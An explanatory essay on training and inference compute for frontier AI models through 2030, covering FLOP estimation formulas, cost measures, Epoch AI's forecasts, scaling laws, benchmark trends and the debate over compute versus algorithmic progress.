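# Training and inference compute for frontier AI to 2030: scale, cost and whether the spending pays

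## What compute is, how it is measured and what is forecast for 2030

Compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to create or run an AI model. Developers have increased the compute they put into their leading models roughly four- to fivefold each year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. Spending has also risen, and Epoch AI now estimates the world's capital expenditure on AI (upfront spending on chips, servers and data centres) at close to $1 trillion a year. Forecasters and investors disagree about whether this growth can last until 2030 and whether the resulting models will earn back their cost.

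Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable models at the time of their release and usually the most compute-intensive as well.

### Training, post-training and inference

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. The developer's software sets the parameters during training. In the first phase, pretraining, it runs the model over trillions of tokens of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

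Post-training follows, and some of it uses prepared examples of good answers to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks with tests, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This takes little human-written material but a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human-generated data led to trillions of generated tokens for training R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

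Training compute covers both pretraining and post-training, including every operation that goes into the model's final parameters (its "weights"). Not all published figures follow this rule. For example, Epoch AI's *Estimation* documents a model database that lists fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column. The difference mattered less when post-training used little compute, but some reports in 2025 suggested that developers would soon use as much compute for it as for pretraining.

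Inference is the use of the finished model, whether by customers asking questions or by the developer's own staff running experiments with it.

Training a model is an upfront cost that doesn't depend on how many people use the model, whereas inference costs rise in proportion to use because every new token requires another pass through the model. More customers therefore reduce the training cost per customer, but revenue still has to cover the inference cost of every answer. A company that wants to stay at the frontier also has to keep training new models, which makes training a recurring expense.

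### Three formulas

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is one FLOP, so a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. FLOP measures the total amount of computation. Chip makers state the speed of their products in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on coarsely rounded numbers counts the same as one on more precise numbers.

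For training, a short rule gives a good approximation:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters.

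The rule is only approximate. The Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based, had 213 million parameters and was trained on about 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI calculated the compute layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from 62 million parameters that work as a look-up table for words and need no multiplication. The rule is more accurate for much larger models because such a table is a small share of their parameters.

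Inference needs the forward pass alone:

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N per token

Inference has used as much compute as training once a model's users have run about three tokens through it for every token it was trained on. This ratio is the same for models of any size, because compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters in both training and inference. The estimate of compute per token leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so it is too low for very long documents.

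Both rules start from the model. An outsider who knows more about the hardware can start there instead:

FLOP delivered = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and time is in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. In an earlier summary of both methods, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models.

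Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and run it for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is a realistic size for a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. By the first formula, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 50 trillion tokens. By the second, a 1,000-token answer from that model would take 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or two seconds of one chip's time at full speed. Training the model would take the same chip about 25,000 years at 40% utilisation.

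Developers of frontier models seldom publish all of these inputs, so estimates can be imprecise. If utilisation in the example is known only to lie between 30% and 50%, the answer lies between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10²⁶, which is a tolerable range. Missing chip counts or dates add more uncertainty. Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, and its most speculative ones a factor of about 31. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. When even second-hand reports are unavailable, Epoch AI sometimes uses a model's test scores to estimate the compute that probably produced them. It advises researchers to exclude those estimates from studies of how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship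 between the two.

The chip in the example is roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100, which is so common in AI data centres that analysts use it as a unit. An "H100-equivalent" is any quantity of hardware with the computing power of one H100, and the unit lets analysts compare companies that use different chips. Google, for instance, designs its own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

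The unit works less well for inference, where the speed of memory and chip-to-chip links often matters as much as arithmetic. In November 2026 Jason Li introduced an index that accounts for both speeds. He estimates in Epoch AI's *Publications* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold.

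### Three prices

News reports attach the word "cost" to at least three different sums.

The largest cost is usually the capital expenditure, or capex, on a cluster, which is what the owner pays to buy the chips and build the data centre around them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that rate, the 100,000-chip cluster in the example would cost $5 billion.

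But the owner can still use the cluster after the run ends. The amortised cost of a run therefore includes only the share of the cluster's life that the run used. If we assume that the owner writes off the $5 billion evenly over five years, a 90-day run uses about 5% of that period and costs about $250 million. A shorter life would raise this cost in proportion. A report that a model cost $5 billion and another that it cost $250 million may therefore describe the same run. Epoch AI found a similar gap for frontier models in 2025, when the hardware cost billions of dollars and the amortised compute cost was reaching hundreds of millions.

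Each sum is only part of the cost of a data centre or a model. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The cost of a model also includes researchers and the experiments done before the final training run.

A developer's yearly compute bill covers its final training runs, the experiments behind them, and inference for all its customers. Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would spend almost $40 billion in a full year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

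Much of this money is rent that developers pay to cloud companies. A cloud company such as Amazon buys the chips, which counts as capex, and recovers the cost over several years by renting them to developers. Adding the cloud company's capex to the developer's compute bill therefore counts the same chips twice.

### The forecast in *AI in 2030*

The best-known attempt to carry these quantities forward to the end of the decade is *AI in 2030*, by David Owen of Epoch AI. Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, presented its findings on 16 September 2025. Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models itself, commissioned the work, and Epoch AI states that the views in it are those of the authors and not necessarily DeepMind's. Owen makes four main claims:

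1. Compute makes progress in AI fairly predictable, as long as more of it keeps improving what models can do.
2. The largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025.
3. The hardware behind them will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The expense is worthwhile if AI can generate trillions of dollars of economic value by raising productivity, and this is plausible.

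The third claim depends on the distinction between the price of hardware and the amortised cost of developing a model. Owen writes in his conclusion that the models themselves "will cost hundreds of billions of dollars". In his detailed findings, that sum is the cost of the necessary hardware, and the amortised cost of developing an individual model is in the billions. His hardware figure also varies, from "over $100B" in Epoch AI's summary to two hundred billion in the introduction of the full text.

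Owen's method is trend extrapolation. He measures how fast each input to AI development (compute, investment, data, chips and electricity) has grown, looks for the causes, and assumes that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it cannot. The trends are exponential, meaning that a quantity multiplies by a similar factor each year. A quantity growing fourfold a year, for example, increases by a factor of 1,024 in five years. Owen defends the method by noting that extending the trend as it stood in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

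He forecasts the abilities of future models in the same way, by extending the curve on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) where scores have begun to rise. He can't do this for tasks on which models have made no progress, so he gives no date for AI that could do any intellectual task a skilled person can. He intends the result as a minimum that includes only the tasks further scaling should make possible, and other advances could add to it.

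The four claims form a loop. Investment buys compute, compute improves the models, and better models promise more economic value, which attracts more investment. Owen says the forecast depends on investment continuing to grow, and he calls investment the largest uncertainty in his projection of training compute. Investors can commit money years before the returns arrive, so the loop can continue for some time on expectations alone.

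Epoch AI gives three credible reasons why the trends might break before 2030. First, investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate AI development tightly. Second, there could be shortages of supplies for the clusters, especially chips and electricity. Third, AI systems could take over a substantial part of AI research, and progress might well be faster than forecast.

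## How far compute predicts what AI can do

Owen's first claim, that compute makes progress fairly predictable, combines two relationships. More compute lowers a language model's prediction error by an amount that developers can estimate in advance, and models with lower prediction error tend to score better on benchmarks. Researchers have a formula for how compute affects error but nothing as precise for how error affects useful ability, which is the subject of most of the dispute about scaling.

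### From compute to prediction error

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. For each token of a text, they take the probability the model gave to the token that came next and calculate its negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all tokens. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. No model can reach zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

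A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to a model's size, data or compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summed up the results in one formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The term with N is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error from having too little data. Their sum is the reducible error. Hoffmann and colleagues then used their results to train a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, and the formula now has the same name.

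*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published numbers in the Chinchilla formula were off. It recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again.

| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
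| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Reducible error left after 1,000 times more compute | 34% | 29% | |

The original team's software averaged the fitting errors over the training runs instead of summing them, so its search for the best values stopped too early. One of the lead authors has confirmed this. The mistake also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values imply that a developer should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the original values. Hoffmann and colleagues also found a ratio of about 20 by two other methods and used it for Chinchilla itself.

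The last row of the table follows from the exponents. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.178 with the corrected values. The thousandfold increase in compute that Owen forecasts for 2030 would therefore leave 1,000^(−0.178), or about 29%, of the reducible error.

The amounts involved are small, even for the earlier example of a model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, its limited size adds 0.032 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.020, for a reducible error of 0.053. A thousand times more compute would allow about 32 times as many parameters and tokens. This would cut the reducible error to 0.015 and the total loss from 1.870 to 1.833, a 2% reduction.

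A 2% fall in loss can be important, because the loss is an average over all tokens and gives a comma the same weight as the digit on which a calculation depends. Developers can't predict from the loss alone what the better model will be able to do.

The example also extrapolates the formula a long way. It assumes about 500 times the compute of Chinchilla, and 1,000 times more again for the 2030 model. The standard error of E is 0.03, more than half of the reducible error in the example. So the fit supports the claim that the reducible error shrinks to roughly a third, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much reducible error today's largest models still have.

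Later work has mostly tested the formula within the range of runs that researchers outside the large companies can afford. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the model sizes reported in 2022 didn't match the standard formula for counting parameters, but the key results held when it repeated the analysis with three ways of counting. Fitting the formula remains delicate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program searches for the best values from each starting point on a grid (4,500 points in the original case) and keeps the best result.

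The form of the equation is also open to challenge. *Skaling* (2026) compares how well Chinchilla's equation and a rival formula predict runs far outside those used for fitting. The two did about equally well when fitted to a full set of runs, but Chinchilla's error was about six times the rival's when they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of that set. A forecast for 2030 also extrapolates far beyond the fitted runs, so the choice of formula adds further uncertainty that the standard errors leave out.

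### From prediction error to benchmark scores

Epoch AI's main evidence on benchmark scores comes from comparing many models by their estimated training compute. One of the tests is GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing on its hardest questions. Some did worse because they mishandled the format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, though scores varied much more around the trend.

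Epoch AI puts the R² between compute and GPQA scores at 0.45, meaning that differences in compute account for 45% of the variation in scores between models. The rest reflects differences in design, data and post-training, along with errors in the compute estimates, which can be large. Compute is therefore useful for predicting the average score of many models but poor for predicting the score of one. The relationship should be closer when a developer enlarges a model but builds and trains it the same way, because fewer other things vary.

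Epoch AI also checked the relationship against GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which was one of the first models known to have used more compute than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 points higher than the earlier GPT-4o on GPQA and 26 points higher on MATH Level 5. Recent gains for each tenfold increase in compute had been 14 points on GPQA and 19 on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI concludes that scaling was working roughly as expected.

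This check is limited because OpenAI has not published how much compute either model used. Dividing the gains by the expected rates gives about 1.4 tenfold increases in compute on both tests, so the gains match those rates exactly only if GPT-4.5 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also came out nine months after GPT-4o, and some of the gain may have come from better methods. The result still rules out a collapse in the returns to compute at that scale.

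None of this helps predict performance on a task where every model still scores at chance level. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the task in about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 95% it completes 60%. A test that records only complete successes therefore shows almost none of the model's early improvement.

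Epoch AI's method of extrapolation has the same limitation. Owen first rescales the scores on a benchmark so that random guessing is 0 and a perfect result is 1. He then keeps only the models that were plausibly the best when they came out, and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date at which the curve reaches the halfway mark, and k sets how steep it is. Once scores reach the middle of the range, both k and t₀ can be estimated fairly well. When all the scores are near zero, a steep curve with a late midpoint fits about as well as a shallow one, so forecasters can't tell from the data whether models will master a task next year or in 2040. Someone who had seen only the GPQA scores of models below 10²⁴ FLOP would have seen a flat line and couldn't have known where it would turn upwards.

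Owen fits this curve to scores by calendar date rather than by compute, and assumes that compute, data and methods will keep improving together as they have so far. If these forecasts prove accurate, that would support extending trends, but it wouldn't show that compute caused the higher scores.

### How the 2025 forecasts have turned out

*AI in 2030* gave dates for several benchmarks, and three of them are early enough to examine.

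| Benchmark | Task | Forecast in September 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software faults, with automatic tests of the result | Solved in 2026 | OpenAI dropped it in February; Epoch AI rated it flawed in September |
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | Solved as early as 2027 | GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
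| RE-Bench | Do research engineering that takes a person about eight hours | Solved in 2027 | The date is still ahead |

The mathematics forecast was too cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% for that model on Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, and Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives 97.6%. In September Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Owen had warned of the opposite error, that his extrapolations might be too aggressive, because benchmarks can be unrepresentative or models can overfit to them. One of his reservations still applies. Many of the problems have numerical answers so that a program can check them, and a model may find a number by brute force, without the reasoning a mathematician would use.

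Owen's forecast for SWE-bench Verified is harder to judge. The best result was around 70% when he made it. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that many of the problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Such tests keep models from legitimately reaching 100%, while exposure in training can raise scores without any gain in skill. Owen had allowed for some noise of this kind but expected it to make little difference. I would count the forecast as neither right nor wrong, because the benchmark no longer gives a trustworthy score to check it against.

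Owen's example of a task without measurable progress was proving a substantive new theorem without help. He thought it plausible that AI would do this before 2030 but said the timing was unclear. Within a year, mathematicians' use of AI in their research was growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. OpenAI says Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Helping with a proof is easier than proving a theorem unaided, but no curve in the 2025 forecast could have predicted when even this change would happen.

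### The pace of progress since 2024

Single benchmarks are hard to use for measuring long trends because AI models tend to saturate them within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks on one scale. The method is similar to comparing students who sat different exams. If some students sat two of the exams, their results show which was harder, and an examiner can then compare students who had no exam in common. The statistical model estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each AI model, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the two into an expected score.

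The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Its scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models matter, according to Globaia, a site that republishes the data. Scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new results. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists SWE-bench Verified and the old, uncorrected FrontierMath problems, but a few flawed benchmarks among 59 should have a limited effect.

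Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Another of its analyses finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. (Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem at length before they answer.) Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard gave a rate of 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The pace has held since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year.

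Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 ECI points a year. If the compute of the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year throughout, a tenfold increase went with a gain of about 9 points among non-reasoning models and about 21 points at the frontier after reasoning models arrived. The change of method appears to have more than doubled the gain associated with the same growth in compute, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which compute drives progress.

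Reasoning training used relatively little compute at first. Developers typically used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP for it, according to 2025 figures in The Decoder, a technology news site, while xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train in total. Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months at the time. At that rate it would have caught up with the largest training runs in under a year, after which it could grow only as fast as total compute. Some of the acceleration might therefore have been a one-off gain. The ECI shows no sign so far that the acceleration is fading, but developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether reasoning training has finished catching up.

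### Has scaling hit a wall?

Commentators have said since late 2024 that scaling is "hitting a wall". They may mean quite different things by this, and Epoch AI distinguishes several of them.

Taken literally, the claim would mean that extra compute no longer reduces a model's prediction error, or loss, as the scaling laws predict. Epoch AI finds little public evidence of this and no particular reason to expect it. But the developers with the largest models rarely publish their losses, so there would be little public evidence even if the scaling laws had broken down.

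A more modest claim is that the loss keeps falling on schedule while useful abilities disappoint. Journalists have attributed this view to researchers inside leading companies. Epoch AI's reply is the GPT-4.5 check, which is fair as far as benchmark scores go. But the ECI also gives the critics some support. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, the best result for a non-reasoning model, but o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. A customer who compared the two could reasonably have thought that the gains were no longer coming from size. I think most of the talk about a wall in early 2025 amounted to this, and that it was right about larger pretraining runs as a way to lead the field but wrong as a forecast of the field's progress.

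Others mean that scaling still works but has become harder, since it takes more money, chips, electricity and data each year. These limits would apply even if every scaling law held perfectly. Epoch AI calls this argument compelling but expects none of the limits to stop the trend before 2030.

Epoch AI argues that training and inference compute work together, because a better-trained model achieves more with the same amount of inference. It was responding to the claim that training no longer matters much because developers can get better answers by using more compute at inference.

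### Compute or better algorithms?

The most serious objection to the compute-centred view is that the effect of compute is hard to separate from the effect of better methods. Training compute has grown every year, and so has algorithmic efficiency, the amount by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Because both have risen together, progress correlates with each of them, and a chart of progress against compute doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute.

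Economists and AI researchers often multiply physical compute by an efficiency factor to get effective compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. A record of the best model at each date reflects only this product, so any other pair of growth rates with the same product would fit the record equally well.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes on half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an informal analysis, plotted the horizons of released models against their training compute and found that horizons were roughly five times longer for each tenfold increase in compute. But the models with more compute were also mostly newer and had better algorithms,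 so compute may not explain the whole increase.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to hold the algorithms fixed by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method. A tenfold increase in compute made the time horizon only about 2.8 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two-thirds of the effect in the informal chart. The rest presumably came from other improvements that accompanied the growth in compute.

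Besiroglu, summarising earlier work on language models, finds a similar split. He reports that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, while physical compute doubled every five to six months. These rates imply that physical compute accounted for perhaps two-thirds of the gains from 2014 to 2023. The estimate leaves out post-training techniques, which researchers estimate give 2-fold to 50-fold improvements.

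The two results probably agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate algorithmic progress directly and get about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Across that range, if compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would account for roughly 30% to 70% of total progress. Over five years, efficiency gains of 2-fold a year multiply to about 30, those of 3.5-fold to about 500, and those of 37-fold to about 70 million. Forecasts of effective compute in 2030 are therefore much more uncertain than forecasts of physical compute, and Owen's thousandfold increase describes only physical compute.

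Newer models beat older ones that used similar compute, as Denain found on both GPQA and MATH Level 5. Owen accepts that algorithms matter, but argues that the most valuable ones, such as the Transformer, were valuable because they let developers make good use of more compute. He adds that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms. If he is right, a forecaster doesn't have to separate the effects of compute and algorithms as long as compute keeps growing at its usual rate. When that growth slows, the forecaster needs to know whether algorithmic progress will slow with it.

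### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues built a model for this case. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, whose main input is compute. New ideas may become harder to find as algorithms improve. After a short adjustment, these assumptions lead to a simple rule:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

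R&D compute covers both training and experiments. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The paper estimates it at 0.454. The percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when experimental compute rises by 1% is r, which an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts at about 0.95. Together these give 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as R&D compute. OpenAI's records from 2018 to 2025 roughly match this. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon should also halve.

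The paper's dates are based on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. The paper extends the slower rate beyond 2030 and assumes that the price of compute keeps falling as before.

Under the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With slower compute growth, this moves to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates because progress towards them mostly comes after compute growth slows, whereas models reach easier milestones before then.

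The test of ε is reasonable but limited. A single slope fitted all 30 data points from the two families well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for models with an inefficient ratio of data to parameters. But most of the time horizons were estimated indirectly from other benchmarks, and the largest models did slightly worse than a straight line would predict. Allowing for this slight flattening increases the forecast delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

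The assumption about experiments matters at least as much. In the basic model, compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Adding human researchers as an input changes the result little, and halving compute growth still reduces growth in the horizon by about 45%. But the model deliberately excludes the possibility that AI systems could do the research and speed up progress without more compute. That simplification was defensible in November 2025, but it looks less safe after a year in which Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Greater use doesn't necessarily mean more research output, and the agents themselves run on compute. But if they raise research productivity substantially, the delays will be shorter than the model implies.

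The slowdown is also an assumption. The paper describes its scenario as mainly illustrative, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending was still growing threefold a year in late 2026.

### The sceptics' case

Some well-known researchers think compute is the wrong thing to extrapolate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who long led AI research at Meta, considers large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text doesn't give a system a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on problems that differ from those in their training data, and that making them larger doesn't fix this.

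Their most persuasive argument concerns measurement. Scaling laws establish that more compute improves the prediction of text. Benchmarks mostly contain short, well-defined problems with checkable answers, because these are easy to score, and developers can use similar problems for reinforcement learning. Scores could therefore rise steadily even if models made little progress on messy, unfamiliar work. Extrapolating the scores wouldn't reveal this, because the benchmarks don't measure the missing abilities.

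Epoch AI concedes much of this. In 2025 Owen wrote that existing models make illogical errors, reason unreliably, use long documents poorly and perform badly at open-ended action. He didn't claim that scaling would remove these limits by 2030.

Owen replies that such gaps have closed before. Models once made poor use of extra inference compute, and many researchers expected that fixing this would require a new method. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was such a method, and it worked once models had become large enough. On this view, scale makes the next method possible, though it doesn't remove every obstacle by itself. Owen admits that the example also counts against him, because such a breakthrough is hard to predict from earlier scores.

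Language models kept improving in 2026, contrary to predictions that they would stall. The ECI rose at the same rate as in the previous two years, and models beat FrontierMath sooner than its publisher had forecast. The year's evidence gives more support to the argument about measurement. In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the institute's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the ECI. One institute's tasks are a small sample, but customers would pay for this kind of work, and no one yet has a curve showing the ECI score at which a model would pass.

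## How large the largest training runs may be in 2030

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Owen's forecast of a thousandfold increase extends that growth by a little over four years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will reach 10²⁹ FLOP. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years at full speed to do that much arithmetic.

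The two headline figures, 1,000 times and 10²⁹ FLOP, describe slightly different forecasts. It is unclear whether the trend has held since 2025, because developers have published almost nothing about the size of their newest models.

### The estimates behind the trend

Epoch AI fits the trend to its estimates of training compute for released models, and it has only a few good estimates for recent years. It lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in July 2026.

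The GPT-4 figure relies on second-hand reports. The Grok 4 figure builds on the estimate for Grok 3, released in February 2025, which is among the better documented at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI used xAI's vague public statements about how much further it had scaled up training to estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 30% to 50% utilisation, that would be 2.7 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The published figure for Grok 4 is a little higher, so xAI would have needed unusually good utilisation, or faster and less precise arithmetic for part of the run.

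Errors of this size make it risky to calculate a growth rate from two models. Compute rose 22-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 3, or about fivefold a year. If the GPT-4 estimate is wrong by a factor of 3, the true rate could be anywhere from threefold to ninefold a year.

The same error matters much less over longer periods. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by a factor of 10,000 in 5.7 years, and an error of a factor of 3 at one end of that period would change the estimated annual growth to only about fourfold or sixfold. Epoch AI gives the same range as the 90% confidence interval for its estimate of fivefold growth. The long-run trend is therefore fairly secure, but a change of pace in the last year or two would be hard to detect even with good data.

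### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can use more compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or running for longer. The growth rates of the three multiply. According to Epoch AI, most of the increase since 2018 has come from more chips, with smaller amounts from longer runs and faster chips.

A white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, splits the growth into slightly different factors. The power drawn by frontier runs grew 2.2-fold a year, mostly because developers used more chips. Each year, leading AI chips also did 40% more computation per unit of energy, and runs became 26% to 50% longer. Multiplying the three gives annual growth of about 3.9-fold (2.2 × 1.4 × 1.26) to 4.6-fold (2.2 × 1.4 × 1.5), close to the four- to fivefold growth in the full series.

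Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs by 40% a year. At that rate, runs would go from 100 days in 2025 to about 14 months by the start of 2030. A competitor that started later could overtake such a long run with newer chips and better methods.

A simple model shows where the limit might lie. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date and has to use the chips and methods available when training starts. These improve by a factor of g each year. Starting d years before the release gives the run d years of computing time but costs it a factor of g^d in improvements, so the result is proportional to:

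d / g^d

This is largest when d = 1 / ln(g). If the speed of available clusters grows threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold, g is 8.4 and the best length is about five and a half months. For a developer that can't afford larger clusters and gains only from better chips and algorithms, g is about 3.9 and the best length is almost nine months. These figures are rough because developers can change some of their methods during a run.

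Commercial pressure shortens runs further. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and Edelman, its head of data, said that a developer has a lot of work to do between pretraining and release, and doesn't want to wait six months to start it. They considered three to six months a reasonable length for a run. Estimates of current run lengths differ. Owen cites reports that runs are settling at around two months, but according to the white paper, many exceed 100 days.

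Researchers at Epoch AI disagree about how fast total compute will grow once training runs stop getting longer. The white paper expects growth in run length to slow to 10% to 20% a year and compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, which would require developers to expand their clusters faster than before. It acknowledges that compute growth might slow instead. Sevilla and Edelman thought a slowdown was more likely and estimated that, without longer runs, compute would grow 2.5-fold to threefold a year.

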